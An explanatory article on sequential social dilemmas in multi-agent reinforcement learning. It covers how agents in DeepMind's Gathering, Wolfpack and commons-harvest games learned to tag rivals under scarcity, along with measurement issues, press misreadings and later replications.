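# Resource competition and aggression among multi-agent reinforcement learners

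## What is a sequential social dilemma, and how do agents learn in one?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several such programs, or agents, into one environment, where each agent's actions affect how much reward the others can get. Since 2017, researchers have used simple video-game worlds of this kind to study whether agents rewarded only for collecting a resource will learn to attack other agents competing for it.

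*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), by Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind, gave the question its present form with a game called Gathering. Two agents move around a grid collecting apples, which are worth one point each and grow back. An agent can also fire a beam that temporarily removes its rival from the game. Neither firing nor being hit directly changes an agent's score. The agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce. In a blog post on the same work, *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (2017), Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues instead asked why self-interested agents ever cooperate. That question comes from social science, as does most of the vocabulary, including "cooperate", "defect", "greed" and "fear". These words need some care when the results are applied to AI safety, where the broader worry is that capable agents might seek power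 whatever their goals.

### A dilemma in a single move

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party does better by acting selfishly, at least in some circumstances, but all would be better off if everyone cooperated. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two suspects are held in separate cells, and each can stay silent (cooperate) or testify against the other (defect). If both stay silent, they serve one year each, and if both testify, they serve two. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the other serves three years. Testifying gives each suspect a shorter sentence whatever the other does, so two suspects who reason this way both testify and serve two years each instead of one.

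Game theorists write such a situation as a table of four payoffs. R is the reward each player gets when both cooperate, and P the punishment each gets when both defect. When one defects against a cooperator, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. Leibo and colleagues call the game a social dilemma when four conditions hold:

1. R > P: both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
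2. R > S: a player prefers mutual cooperation to being the only cooperator.
3. 2R > T + S: cooperating together beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. Either T > R, which they call greed, or P > S, which they call fear. Both may hold.

The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4 meets all four conditions: 3 > 1, 3 > 0, 6 > 4, and, for the fourth, both 4 > 3 and 1 > 0. Two other classic games meet the fourth condition in only one of these two ways.

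| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

In Chicken, a player gains by defecting against a cooperator but does worst if both defect, so cooperating is the better response to a partner who will defect. In the Stag Hunt, nobody gains by exploiting a cooperator, and the only reason to defect is the risk that the other player will. Greed and fear here are differences between payoffs in the game's table. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organisations, explicitly excludes any reference to thought or feeling from the two terms, and the same applies to the agents in these experiments.

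### Dilemmas that unfold over time

The table treats cooperating and defecting as single moves. Outside the table, defecting usually takes effort and has to be learned. An agent in Gathering has no "defect" action. It can step in four directions, turn left or right, stand still or fire, and to get rid of its rival it must find it, line up with it and hit it twice. Leibo and colleagues list several features of real dilemmas that the table leaves out. Real dilemmas stretch over time, and the labels "cooperative" and "defecting" apply to whole courses of behavior, which can be more or less cooperative. The players also don't commit themselves at the same instant, so one can often see what the other is starting to do and respond. And they act on partial information about the world and each other.

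To capture all this they use a Markov game. At every step the game is in some state (where the agents stand, which apples are out), each agent receives an observation of part of that state, and all of them act at once. The joint action determines, possibly with some chance involved, the next state and a separate reward for each agent. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes. What an agent tries to maximise is its expected total reward with later rewards marked down,

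V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are its rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The default in Gathering was 0.99, which makes an apple a hundred steps away worth about 0.37 of an apple now. At 0.9 the same apple would be worth about 0.00003, practically nothing. The setting matters a good deal for a beam whose benefits all come later.

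A sequential social dilemma is a Markov game in which cooperating and defecting are whole policies, and the long-run payoffs of those policies satisfy the four inequalities. To test whether a game qualifies, the experimenter first sorts policies by a measured behaviour, such as how often they fire the beam. Policies below a lower threshold count as cooperating, those above a higher threshold count as defecting, and those in between belong to neither group. The experimenter then draws a policy for each player from these two groups, runs an episode, and records both returns in the matching cell of a two-by-two table. Repeating this until the average returns settle produces an empirical payoff matrix. The experimenter checks its four values against the inequalities, as with the Prisoner's Dilemma above.

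In practice, Leibo and colleagues sorted policies a little more loosely than the definition implies. For Gathering, they classed policies as cooperators if they were trained where apples were plentiful and a tagged rival soon came back, and as defectors if they were trained where apples were scarce and a tagged rival stayed away for long. Beam use differed between these conditions, so the labels are reasonable. But the training conditions may affect more than how readily a policy fires the beam, and any other differences in behavior would also affect the payoffs.

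Later researchers have distinguished cooperation from defection in other ways. In *SocialJax*, a suite of such games built for fast training, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) took their cooperators from agents trained on the group's pooled reward and their defectors from agents trained each on its own reward. Such a defector need never attack anyone. In one of the harvesting games, it typically defects by eating the last apple in a patch, after which nothing grows there. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) judged cooperation by its results, because it comes in degrees and is hard to identify from a policy. They counted a group as fully cooperating when its total reward matched that of agents trained as a team. "Defection" in this literature is therefore broader and less consistently defined than "aggression", and findings about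 one do not necessarily apply to the other.

A two-by-two table is not enough for more than two players, so Guo and colleagues use a version in which the payoff to each kind of policy depends on how many players cooperate. Each player must still get a higher payoff when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, or than from cooperating while the others defect. Fear now means that defecting gives a higher payoff than cooperating when few others cooperate, and greed means that it does so when many others cooperate. The definition is still used, and *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to games played by language models.

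We can conclude less from an empirical payoff matrix than its resemblance to a textbook game suggests. In *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, a survey of the general method, Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) stress that such a matrix is a model of the underlying game, because it normally covers only some of the possible strategies and estimates their payoffs from noisy simulations. If the matrix for Gathering is a Prisoner's Dilemma, that result applies only to the particular peaceful and aggressive policies tested. A third policy that neither the experimenter nor the learner has found might beat both.

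The matrix also doesn't show which behaviour is easier to learn. In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) built eight versions of a Stag Hunt on a five-by-five grid. Two agents that reached the stag together got 25 points each, an agent that reached it alone lost 1, and a plant was worth 2. The versions differed only in whether the agents and the stag started from fixed or random places, and in whether the stag moved at random or towards the nearest agent. Several versions map to the same matrix, yet the results differed widely. In three of the four versions with a randomly moving stag, the agents settled almost entirely for plants, earning a combined 4 points when hunting together would have earned them 50. In the other five versions, they earned far more. Researchers therefore have to train agents to find out whether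 they will fight.

### Independent Q-learning

In the Gathering experiments, each agent learned by deep Q-learning. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) had used this method to train a neural network on Atari video games from only the screen image and the score. The network estimates Q(s, a), the discounted total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as it can from then on. In Gathering the network was small, with two hidden layers of 32 units and one output for each of the eight actions.

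Learning proceeds in a loop. The agent looks at its surroundings and usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with some probability it acts at random, so that it also tries things that look unpromising. That probability started at 1 in Gathering and fell to 0.1 over training. The agent then stores what happened (the situation, the action, the reward and the situation that followed) in a memory of, by default, 100,000 such records, from which the oldest keep dropping out. Finally it draws records at random from the memory and corrects its estimates with the rule

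Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

In this formula, r is the reward received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The expression in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one, which adds the reward to the discounted value of the best next action. The learning rate η sets how much of that difference each update closes. Mnih and colleagues explain that drawing records at random breaks up the strong similarity between consecutive moments, which would otherwise make learning inefficient and sometimes unstable.

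This rule can make an action attractive even if it brings no immediate reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent values firing at 5, and that the decisive shot removes the rival and leads to a situation where the best move is worth 8. The reward for the shot is 0. The better informed estimate is 0 + 0.99 × 8 = 7.92, so the value of firing rises towards it, reaching about 5.3 after one update if η is 0.1. Over many repetitions, the value of collecting apples undisturbed spreads back to the shot that removed the rival, then to the first hit, then to the turn that brought the rival into the line of fire. The agent can learn this sequence without any hostility, but random exploration must produce it often enough for the rule to update these values.

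The learners are "independent" in that each runs this loop as if it were alone. Each agent sees itself as blue and its opponent as red, and it treats the opponent as a moving part of the environment. But the opponent is learning too, so an approach that was safe when the opponent fired at random becomes dangerous once it has learned to aim. The older records in memory are then out of date, which is one reason to keep discarding them. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary. The usual proofs that Q-learning finds the best policy assume that the environment's rules don't change, so they don't apply here. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that independent learners may never settle, though they often do tolerably well in practice.

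An independent learner also cannot reason about its influence on what others learn. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) give an example in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* The first player gets one point more from moving Down than from moving Up, whatever the second player does. If it sticks to Down, the second player learns to answer Left, and the first ends up with 2 points a round. If it sticks to Up, the second player learns to answer Right, and the first gets 3, so it gains by teaching the second player. Leibo and colleagues describe their agents' lack of such reasoning as a form of bounded rationality. This limits what the experiments can show, because an agent may well learn to avoid a rival that shoots, but it does not shoot in order to influence what the rival learns.

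Shoham and colleagues had argued that the field was mixing up several aims. Among these were prescriptive work, on how an agent ought to learn, and descriptive work, on how natural agents such as people and animals do learn in one another's company. Descriptive work needs a good reason for its choice of learning rule. Leibo and colleagues place their work in the descriptive category, since they fix a learning rule and study the social effects that emerge from it. They chose this rule, despite its obvious blind spot, because it belongs to a family of algorithms that scientists regard as a candidate theory of habit-learning in animals. They accordingly limit the model to whatever part of cooperation comes about "by habit". That reason is very important for claims about human conflict. It matters less for claims about artificial learners, since the learner in the experiment is one, but the results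 then apply only to this learning rule until somebody tests another. Even if agents that learn this way end up shooting each other, shooting may not have been the best policy available to them.

### The beam, and what counts as aggression

In Gathering, the beam travels in a straight line. A rival that it hits twice is "tagged" and leaves the game for a fixed number of steps, which the experimenters can vary. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) uses a similar "time-out beam" in a harvesting game for larger groups, where a single hit removes an agent for 25 steps. Neither game adds or subtracts points for tagging, but an agent isn't picking apples while it chases and aims, and its target can't pick any during the time-out.

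"Aggression" in Gathering is the number of times an agent fires, divided by the time during which both agents are in play. Without that division, an agent that spent half the episode in time-out would look peaceful because it was absent. The rate counts all shots equally, including misses and shots at an empty field. It also stays above zero while the agents explore, because an agent that chooses randomly among eight actions on a tenth of its steps will fire by accident on roughly one step in eighty. Differences between conditions are therefore more informative than the rate alone. Perolat and colleagues instead measured how many agents remained in play. Their "peace" score is the average number of agents not in time-out, so twelve agents who never tag one another score 12, and the score falls to 9 if on average three of them are in time-out.

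Neither measure is easy to compare across papers, because the beam's effect varies. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), it freezes its target for 25 steps, and a target hit again within 50 steps loses 10 points, so the beam is as much a means of punishment as of removal. In *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), a hit only moves the target to a random starting place. Freezing a rival stops it from competing for 25 steps, while moving it only forces it to walk a short way back, so agents would probably learn to use the two beams for different reasons, if they learn to use them at all.

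Exclusion means keeping others away from part of a resource, by tagging them or holding an entrance. It matters most for common-pool resources, such as fisheries and pastures, which are hard to fence off and where whatever one user takes leaves less for the rest. No single action counts as excluding, so Perolat and colleagues inferred it from where agents went and what they collected. An agent able to tag others kept to a smaller part of the map than the others did and still gathered more apples. If the others have learned to stay away, an agent could in principle hold its ground while rarely firing its tagging beam, and anyone counting beam actions would classify it as peaceful.

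## Do two agents attack each other when apples are scarce?

In the game Gathering, they did. Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of deep Q-learners in many versions of it and found that the agents fired more when apples took longer to grow back. They also fired more when a tagged rival stayed out of the game for longer.

An episode of Gathering lasts 1,000 steps. At each step, each agent receives a 16-by-21-pixel colour image of the grid around it, with one pixel per square, and chooses one of eight actions. The image reaches 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side, so it shows nearby apples and, if close enough, the rival, but not either agent's score. Training lasted 40 million steps, or about 40,000 episodes.

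After an agent takes an apple, the square stays empty for a set number of steps before a new apple appears. Leibo and colleagues used this delay to control how abundant apples were. In a hypothetical example, one square can supply at most about 100 apples in an episode with a delay of 10 steps, and at most about 10 with a delay of 100 steps. The countdown starts only when an agent takes the apple, so if the agents leave an apple untouched while they fight, the next one appears later and the pair collects fewer apples.

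The other setting was how long an agent is removed after being hit twice. The agents fought more when removals were longer. A longer removal gives the attacker more time alone with the apples, though it aims and fires just as before. Leibo and colleagues call this setting "conflict-cost", which is confusing because it suggests a loss to the attacker, when the loss falls on the target.

In their main text, Leibo and colleagues describe policies as highly aggressive if they came from environments with either scarce apples or long removals, but in the caption to the same results they mention environments with both. The caption is probably more reliable at the extremes, because if a removal lasted a single step, hitting a rival twice would not be worthwhile however scarce the apples were. The differences between environments appeared early in training and mostly persisted, and where beam use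 changed later, it nearly always rose. In their blog post, Leibo and colleagues wrote that agents with enough apples learn to coexist peacefully, but they measured only that these agents fired less, which is a weaker result.

### Why most of the dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas

To find out what kind of game the agents faced, Leibo and colleagues ran matches among their "cooperators" and "defectors". They used the results to build an empirical payoff matrix for each combination of how long apples took to reappear and how long a tagged agent was removed. Some of the games were not social dilemmas, either because agents scored no higher when both were peaceful than when both tagged, or because neither greed nor fear gave them a reason to defect. Most of the social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which both greed and fear are reasons to defect.

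An agent can attack out of greed, because removing a peaceful rival lets it take all the apples. It can also attack out of fear of being the only one shot. Leibo and colleagues explain that when both agents fire, they typically take turns being out of the game, so each gets some time alone with the apples. An agent that never fires back doesn't get that time.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two peaceful agents collect 50 apples each. If only one agent tags, it collects 80 and its rival collects 15. If both tag, they collect 40 each. Then T = 80, R = 50, P = 40 and S = 15, which meets all the conditions for a Prisoner's Dilemma. If two taggers both stopped tagging, each would gain 10 apples, but if only one stopped, it would lose 25.

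People playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can cooperate for as long as the other player does and retaliate otherwise. The agents in Gathering were poorly equipped to do this. Leibo said in an e-mail to Bloomberg, reprinted in TechCentral's *When our robot overlords arrive, will they decide to kill us*, that they had no short-term memory and so could not infer the other agent's intentions. An agent could react to a rival in view but could not remember whether it had been shot by that rival a hundred steps earlier.

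### Wolfpack, where the difficult behaviour is cooperation

Leibo and colleagues ran a second game, Wolfpack, alongside Gathering. Two learning agents, the wolves, chase a third, the prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance (the capture radius) receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. This rule reflects the idea that a lone wolf may lose the carcass to scavengers, which two wolves can fend off together. Defecting in Wolfpack means catching the prey without waiting for the partner, so it doesn't involve attacking the partner.

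The experimenters measured defection as two minus the average number of wolves present at a capture. The score is 0 if both wolves are always there and 1 if the hunter is always alone. Raising the reward for joint captures or widening the capture radius led to more joint captures. The radius result is partly built into the measure, because a wider radius also counts a partner that just happens to be nearby. The wolves learned two ways of cooperating. Sometimes they met first and then hunted together, and sometimes one wolf found the prey and waited beside it for the other.

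The payoff matrices for Wolfpack included Prisoner's Dilemmas, as in Gathering, as well as Chicken and Stag Hunt games. If only payoffs mattered, a change in the learners should have the same effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma versions of both games. Leibo and colleagues tested this by varying three properties of the agents.

| Change to the agents | Beam use in Gathering | Lone captures in Wolfpack |
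|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | More | More |
| Larger replay memory | Less | Less |
| Larger neural network | More | Less |

Leibo and colleagues suggest that a higher discount factor favours tagging in Gathering because the benefit of tagging is delayed. When apples were so abundant that they grew back faster than a single agent could collect them, a rival did not reduce an agent's harvest, and even agents with a high discount factor did not learn to attack. In Wolfpack, wolves with a higher discount factor hunted alone more often, although by the same reasoning one would expect them to wait for a partner more, since waiting also means giving up a quick reward for a larger one later. Leibo and colleagues do not explain this result.

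Leibo and colleagues compared the default replay memory, which holds roughly the last 100 episodes, with one ten times larger. They reason that the larger memory gives an agent more experience of the other's behaviour. In Gathering, they argue, this helps it both to aim and to dodge, but it helps dodging more, so tagging becomes less rewarding. In Wolfpack, it gives the wolves more opportunity to learn to coordinate. This explanation is plausible, but they report no measure of dodging. A larger memory also keeps more out-of-date records, which could cause some of the fall in beam use. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) warn about such records in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*.

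Of the three changes, only network size had opposite effects in the two games. Leibo and colleagues explain the difference by how hard each behaviour is to learn. In Gathering, an agent can pick apples while almost ignoring its rival, but tagging requires finding the rival and taking aim. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone, since a lone hunter needs to attend only to the prey. On this account, a larger network makes the more complicated behaviour easier to learn, which is tagging in Gathering and hunting together in Wolfpack.

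If larger networks fire more because aiming is hard, then making aiming easier, for instance with a wider beam, should narrow the gap between large and small networks. The experiment did not test this prediction. A game in which peaceful play takes more skill than fighting should reverse the gap. Leibo and colleagues mention one such case, a narrow corridor where one agent has to stand aside to let another pass. They also note that even in Gathering, the most efficient peaceful play takes some coordination, because two agents waste effort when they both head for the same apple.

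### "Smarter AI is more aggressive"

The press took a different lesson from the network result. In the blog post, Leibo and colleagues wrote that agents able to carry out more complex strategies tagged more often "no matter how we vary the scarcity of apples", and directly below they reported the opposite result for Wolfpack. Bloomberg's report, as reprinted by TechCentral, called the agents with larger networks "more intelligent agents" and described the finding as chilling. Gizmodo's *Google Test Of AI's Killer Instinct Shows We Should Be Very Careful* said that the larger network was quicker to sabotage its rival. HuffPost UK's *Google's New AI Becomes 'Highly Aggressive' To Get What It Wants* said that agents with more sophisticated networks were more aggressive.

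Most of these outlets did report Wolfpack. The *Daily Express* did not, and Jed (2017) criticized its article in detail in *News distortion example*. A more common mistake was to report both games but still draw a general conclusion from Gathering. Morris (2017), in *Google is Studying How Robots Will Collaborate*, inferred that smart robots have no inherent hesitation about harming one another, or presumably people, and then reported that smarter agents were more likely to work together in Wolfpack. *Deepmind discovers the prisoners dilemma*, a blog post by specialists at REINS, a Utrecht University research project, rightly says that everything depends on the game but swaps the network results for the two games.

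ScienceAlert gave the most mistaken account. It wrote that the "less intelligent" versions left their beams unused and that aggression set in only with increasingly complex ones. Leibo and colleagues compared only two network sizes, and the small networks also fired more as apples became scarcer. The default network, which was also small, learned highly aggressive policies in the main experiment. Leibo and colleagues used "highly aggressive" to describe policies trained with scarce apples or long removals, but the press applied the phrase to advanced networks. ScienceAlert also wrote that the system turned aggressive when it felt it was about to lose, but the agents had no information about who was winning.

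The researchers encouraged some of this by suggesting that the number of units could stand for an agent's "cognitive capacity". A larger network can represent a more complicated rule for choosing actions, but it did not give these agents a memory or any ability to reason about what the rival was learning. Still, the result should not be dismissed altogether, because agents with the larger network did fire more in Gathering across the range of scarcity tested. If attacking a rival increases reward and is hard to do well, a more capable learner is more likely to discover it, which is a reasonable concern. That concern applies to situations of this particular kind, though, and the same increase in capacity had the opposite effect in Wolfpack.

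In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied groups of AI agents that repeatedly decided whether to try to use a shared resource of limited capacity. When the resource was scarce, reinforcement learning and a greater diversity of models both made dangerous overloads more likely. The overloads happened because too many agents tried to use the resource at once, without any agent removing a rival.

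Loukides (2017), in *Artificial intelligence*, objected that the experiment shows nothing. Agents that can fire a beam will fire it, he argued, and anyone who dislikes this should not give them one. This is a fair answer to commentators who were shocked that the agents lacked scruples, since nothing in their training could have supplied any. But every agent in Gathering had the beam, and some used it much more than others. Loukides expected a computer to shoot only as part of an efficient strategy. The experiment gives some idea of when a simple learner finds such a strategy. This was not obvious beforehand, because shots earn no direct reward and the agents had to discover their benefits by chance.

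### Problems with the measurements

The scarcity result is based on how often agents fired their beams, which includes misses and accidental shots from exploration. At the final exploration rate, there are about 12 accidental shots per episode. They are equally common in every environment, so they can't explain why agents fired more when apples were scarce. They matter more for claims that agents were peaceful when apples were plentiful, because a low firing rate might consist largely of accidental shots.

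Long removals may also inflate the measured rate of firing. Leibo and colleagues divided the number of shots by the time both agents were in play, but did not say whether they left out shots fired while the rival was away. If they did not, longer removals would raise the rate even if the agents behaved no differently. For example, an agent that fires on 2 per cent of its steps, regardless of where its rival is, fires 20 times in 1,000 steps. If the rival is out of the game for half of those steps, the 20 shots are divided by 500 and the rate comes out as 4 per cent. This is less of a problem for the effect of scarcity, because slower apple regrowth does not itself keep anyone out of play. But once scarcity has led to more tagging, the extra removals could exaggerate the increase.

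The lack of data on hits most weakens the explanation of the network effect, which is that larger networks are better at aiming. Beam use doesn't measure aim. An agent with poor aim might fire less because its shots rarely achieve anything, or more because it keeps missing. Hits per shot and the time each agent spent out of the game would help distinguish these cases.

The payoff matrices have a different weakness, because the experimenters trained the "cooperators" and "defectors" in different environments. A cooperator trained where apples were plentiful and removals were short had little reason to learn to dodge. When matched with an aggressive policy in a game with long removals, it may have done worse than a peaceful agent that had practised dodging. That would make S too low and exaggerate the fear in the game. With a more skilful peaceful policy, some of the Prisoner's Dilemmas might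 have been games of Chicken, in which staying peaceful against an attacker is better than fighting back.

An unfamiliar partner can also lower an agent's score, even when both trained in the same environment. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) tested this by training pairs of independent learners several times, changing only the random seed, and then matching agents from different runs. In a laser-tag game, where each tag earned a point, the mismatched pairs lost 34 per cent of their reward on the smallest map and 72 per cent on the largest. In a version of Gathering without tagging, they lost only 0.3 per cent. Apparently, agents can pick apples well beside any partner, but how well they shoot and dodge depends on whom they trained against. Gathering with the beam involves both kinds of skill, so unfamiliarity probably lowers the scores in its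 payoff matrices by some unknown amount.

Wang and colleagues avoided the difference in environments by training both kinds of policy in the same Gathering game and changing the rewards instead. Each agent received its own reward plus a fraction of the other's. With the fraction set to 0, an agent learned to maximise only its own reward, and with it set to 1, it learned to maximise the total. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it changes what a cooperator is. The cooperators in the original experiment were as self-interested as the defectors, but had trained in environments where they gained less from attacking.

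### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

Several groups have rebuilt Gathering, mostly to study questions other than scarcity. Wang and colleagues cite the scarcity effect as an established result and use the game to train an agent that adapts to how cooperative its opponent is. Ji, Qin and Lei (2023) tested whether a central planner could make the agents cooperate by giving them extra rewards, and found that it could not. Their student project at ETH Zurich, *Adaptive Mechanism Design in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, included what they believed to be the first open implementations of Gathering and Wolfpack, published six years after the original paper.

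Their version of Gathering also differs from the original in ways that affect the value of an attack. One hit is enough to remove a rival, an agent loses 0.05 points when it collects nothing, and the agents have a memory and learn by a different algorithm. Ji and colleagues assume, but do not test, that cooperation comes naturally when resources are abundant. They also state this assumption backwards, associating abundance with a large value of the parameter that sets how long apples take to return, although in their own game a larger value makes apples scarcer.

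*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) keeps closer to the original rules, with two hits for a removal, but it fixes both the apple delay and the removal at 25 steps, so it can't show how scarcity affects aggression. In *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021), "Gathering" refers to a different game, the harvesting game of Perolat and colleagues, where apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby. An agent in that game can destroy the supply by eating too much, which is impossible when every apple returns on a timer, so its results can't count as replications of the original game.

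None of this work contradicts the scarcity effect, but it assumes the effect more often than it tests it. No one seems to have independently repeated the original experiment with the same kind of learner, varying how long apples take to reappear and how long agents are removed.

*Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* (2018) offers some support from another game, Survivor, in which many agents compete for food. With 225 agents, they gathered food and left one another alone. With 630, those close to the food rushed towards it, while those further away formed groups and killed other agents. The pattern resembles the one in Gathering, and it appeared with a different learning method. It is weaker evidence, however, because agents earned a point for attacking as part of a group. That rule applied at both population sizes, so it doesn't explain the difference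 by itself, but crowding could have increased the killing by providing more partners for group attacks as well as by making food scarcer.

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025) describes the nearest parallel to varying the length of removals in Gathering. In its simulation, a full-strength attack killed its target at once. Halving the damage led to considerably fewer attacks per agent and fewer deaths per attack, and the agents spent more time looking for food. Halving it again made little further difference. In both environments, agents attacked less when an attack achieved less for the same effort. Weaker attacks in the simulation mean that each kill takes more hits, whereas a shorter removal in Gathering reduces the attacker's gain from tagging but not the effort it takes.

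## How do groups of agents learn to shut others out of a shared resource?

In Gathering, agents could fight over apples but could not use them up, because every apple returned after a fixed delay. Fisheries and pastures can be used up, because next year's growth depends on how much people leave this year. Perolat and colleagues built this dependence into their commons-harvest game and trained independent Q-learners in it, usually in groups of twelve. The agents first learned to harvest so fast that they destroyed the supply. Later they learned to tag one another, and the supply recovered.

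The agents and their controls are much the same as in Gathering, but tagging a rival is easier because the beam is five squares wide and one hit is enough.

### How a patch of apples dies

At every step, each empty apple square can grow a new apple. The chance depends on how many apples are within two squares of it.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 |
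| 3 or 4 | 0.05 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 |

In a cross-shaped patch of five apple squares, far from any other apples, each square is within two squares of the others, so apples regrow only while at least one is left in the patch. An agent that eats all five gets nothing more from the patch until the game resets at the end of the episode, so it does much worse than an agent that always leaves some apples and eats only what grows beyond those.

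| Apples always left standing | Empty squares | Chance of regrowth for each | New apples in 1,000 steps (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.05 | 50 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.05 | 100 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.01 | 30 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.01 | 40 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose only one apple is left. Eating it gives an agent a reward of 1 immediately. If the agent leaves it and eats only the apples that grow around it, it gets one about every 25 steps. With the default discount factor of 0.99, those later apples are worth about 4 apples now, so an agent alone with the patch should leave the last apple. If a rival is about to eat it, leaving it is worth nothing. Even if twelve agents all held back and shared the later apples equally, each share would be worth about a third of an apple now, which is less than the reward for eating the last one. Perolat and colleagues cite the general rule from economics that people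 keep taking from a shared resource as long as their own share of the damage is smaller than their own gain.

The agents can learn to hold back when doing so earns more reward. Perolat and colleagues trained a single agent on a small map where an agent moving at random sometimes ate every apple. The trained agent learned close to the best possible route, harvesting steadily without wiping out the apples. So when groups of the same learners destroy the supply, we can't attribute this to a learning rule that can't learn to leave apples for later.

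### Four ways to describe a group

One agent's score doesn't show well how a whole group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues defined four measures for the group. In the formulas below, N is the number of agents, T the number of steps in an episode, and Rᵢ the total reward of agent i.

- **Efficiency**, U = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / T, is the group's total harvest per step, averaged over episodes.
- **Equality**, E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ), is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It is 1 if all agents collect the same amount. If one agent out of twelve collects everything, it is 1/12, or about 0.08.
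- **Sustainability** is the average step at which agents collect their apples. A steady harvest over 1,000 steps gives about 500, while a steady harvest that stops at step 500 because the apples have run out gives about 250.
- **Peace** is the average number of agents not in time-out, as explained earlier.

Sustainability measures only when agents collect apples, so it would also be high for agents that wandered around and found their apples late. It therefore needs to be read together with efficiency. If both are high, the group is collecting many apples and still collecting them late in the episode.

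### Plenty, collapse and recovery

Perolat and colleagues followed these measures through training on a large open map. One agent alone could not deplete the resource on this map, but several harvesting at once could do so fairly easily. The researchers divide training into three phases, which they call naïvety, tragedy and maturity.

For roughly the first 900 episodes, apples stayed plentiful. The agents began by moving at random and eating whatever they ran into, and this early harvest was close to the largest the group ever achieved. They gradually learned to head for dense clusters of apples. They also stopped using the beam, which removed a rival for 25 steps, so the peace score rose. Shooting took time away from eating and brought no detectable benefit while there were enough apples for everyone.

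The collapse happened because the agents got better at harvesting. From about episode 900, they ate the apples too quickly for them to grow back. At the worst point, the group collected less than half as many apples per episode as it had when its members moved at random, and no apples were left about 500 steps into an episode. Each agent had improved at the task its rewards trained it to do, but all of them were worse off. Someone tracking only harvesting skill would have missed the problem, which is why Perolat and colleagues argue for measures of the whole group.

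Recovery began around episode 1,500. With hardly any apples left, the agents discovered that tagging a rival could save an apple the rival would otherwise have eaten. Up to this point the behavior matches Gathering, but as training continued, the agents learned to tag one another even where apples were more and more abundant. The peace score kept falling, while efficiency and sustainability rose slightly above their original levels.

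That spread bears on the idea that agents fight because of scarcity. Scarcity seems to have been necessary for these agents to discover how to use the beam, since they had dropped it during the earlier period of plenty. After that, they used it even in conditions where they had previously left one another alone. A likely reason is that abundance in this game doesn't last when twelve skilled agents are harvesting. A rival near a healthy patch threatens later harvests even when there is currently enough for both.

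### Why fighting increased the harvest

Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to fewer agents harvesting at once. A tagged agent eats nothing for 25 steps, so frequent tagging keeps a good part of the group absent and gives the apples time to grow back. To keep an average of three out of twelve agents in time-out, for example, the group needs 120 hits in 1,000 steps, or about one every eight steps. The remaining agents can eat freely with less danger of exhausting a patch. This explanation doesn't require any agent to aim at conservation or to have learned restraint.

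Perolat and colleagues repeated the training with the tagging beam disabled. Sustainability ended up considerably lower, and the agents often ate all the apples before the episode ended, so the recovery did depend on the beam. The control doesn't establish how the beam produced it, because without the beam agents can neither reduce the number of harvesters nor defend a patch that they intend to harvest slowly. A better control, which Perolat and colleagues don't report, would remove agents at random, just as often and for just as long. If the apples recovered equally well, the smaller number of harvesters would be enough to explain the recovery.

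Some separate evidence suggests that the number of harvesters matters. In a related harvesting game, Willis and colleagues started with one agent and added others until there were seven. Groups of two to four kept up a good total harvest in all five repetitions, while groups of five to seven collapsed. One agent alone did better than any group, even when the seven agents shared their rewards equally and so had no motive to grab apples from one another. With shared rewards, all seven would have gained if one had harvested while the other six stayed in an empty corner. Time-outs in the commons game similarly keep some agents from harvesting, though by force and with different agents absent at different times.

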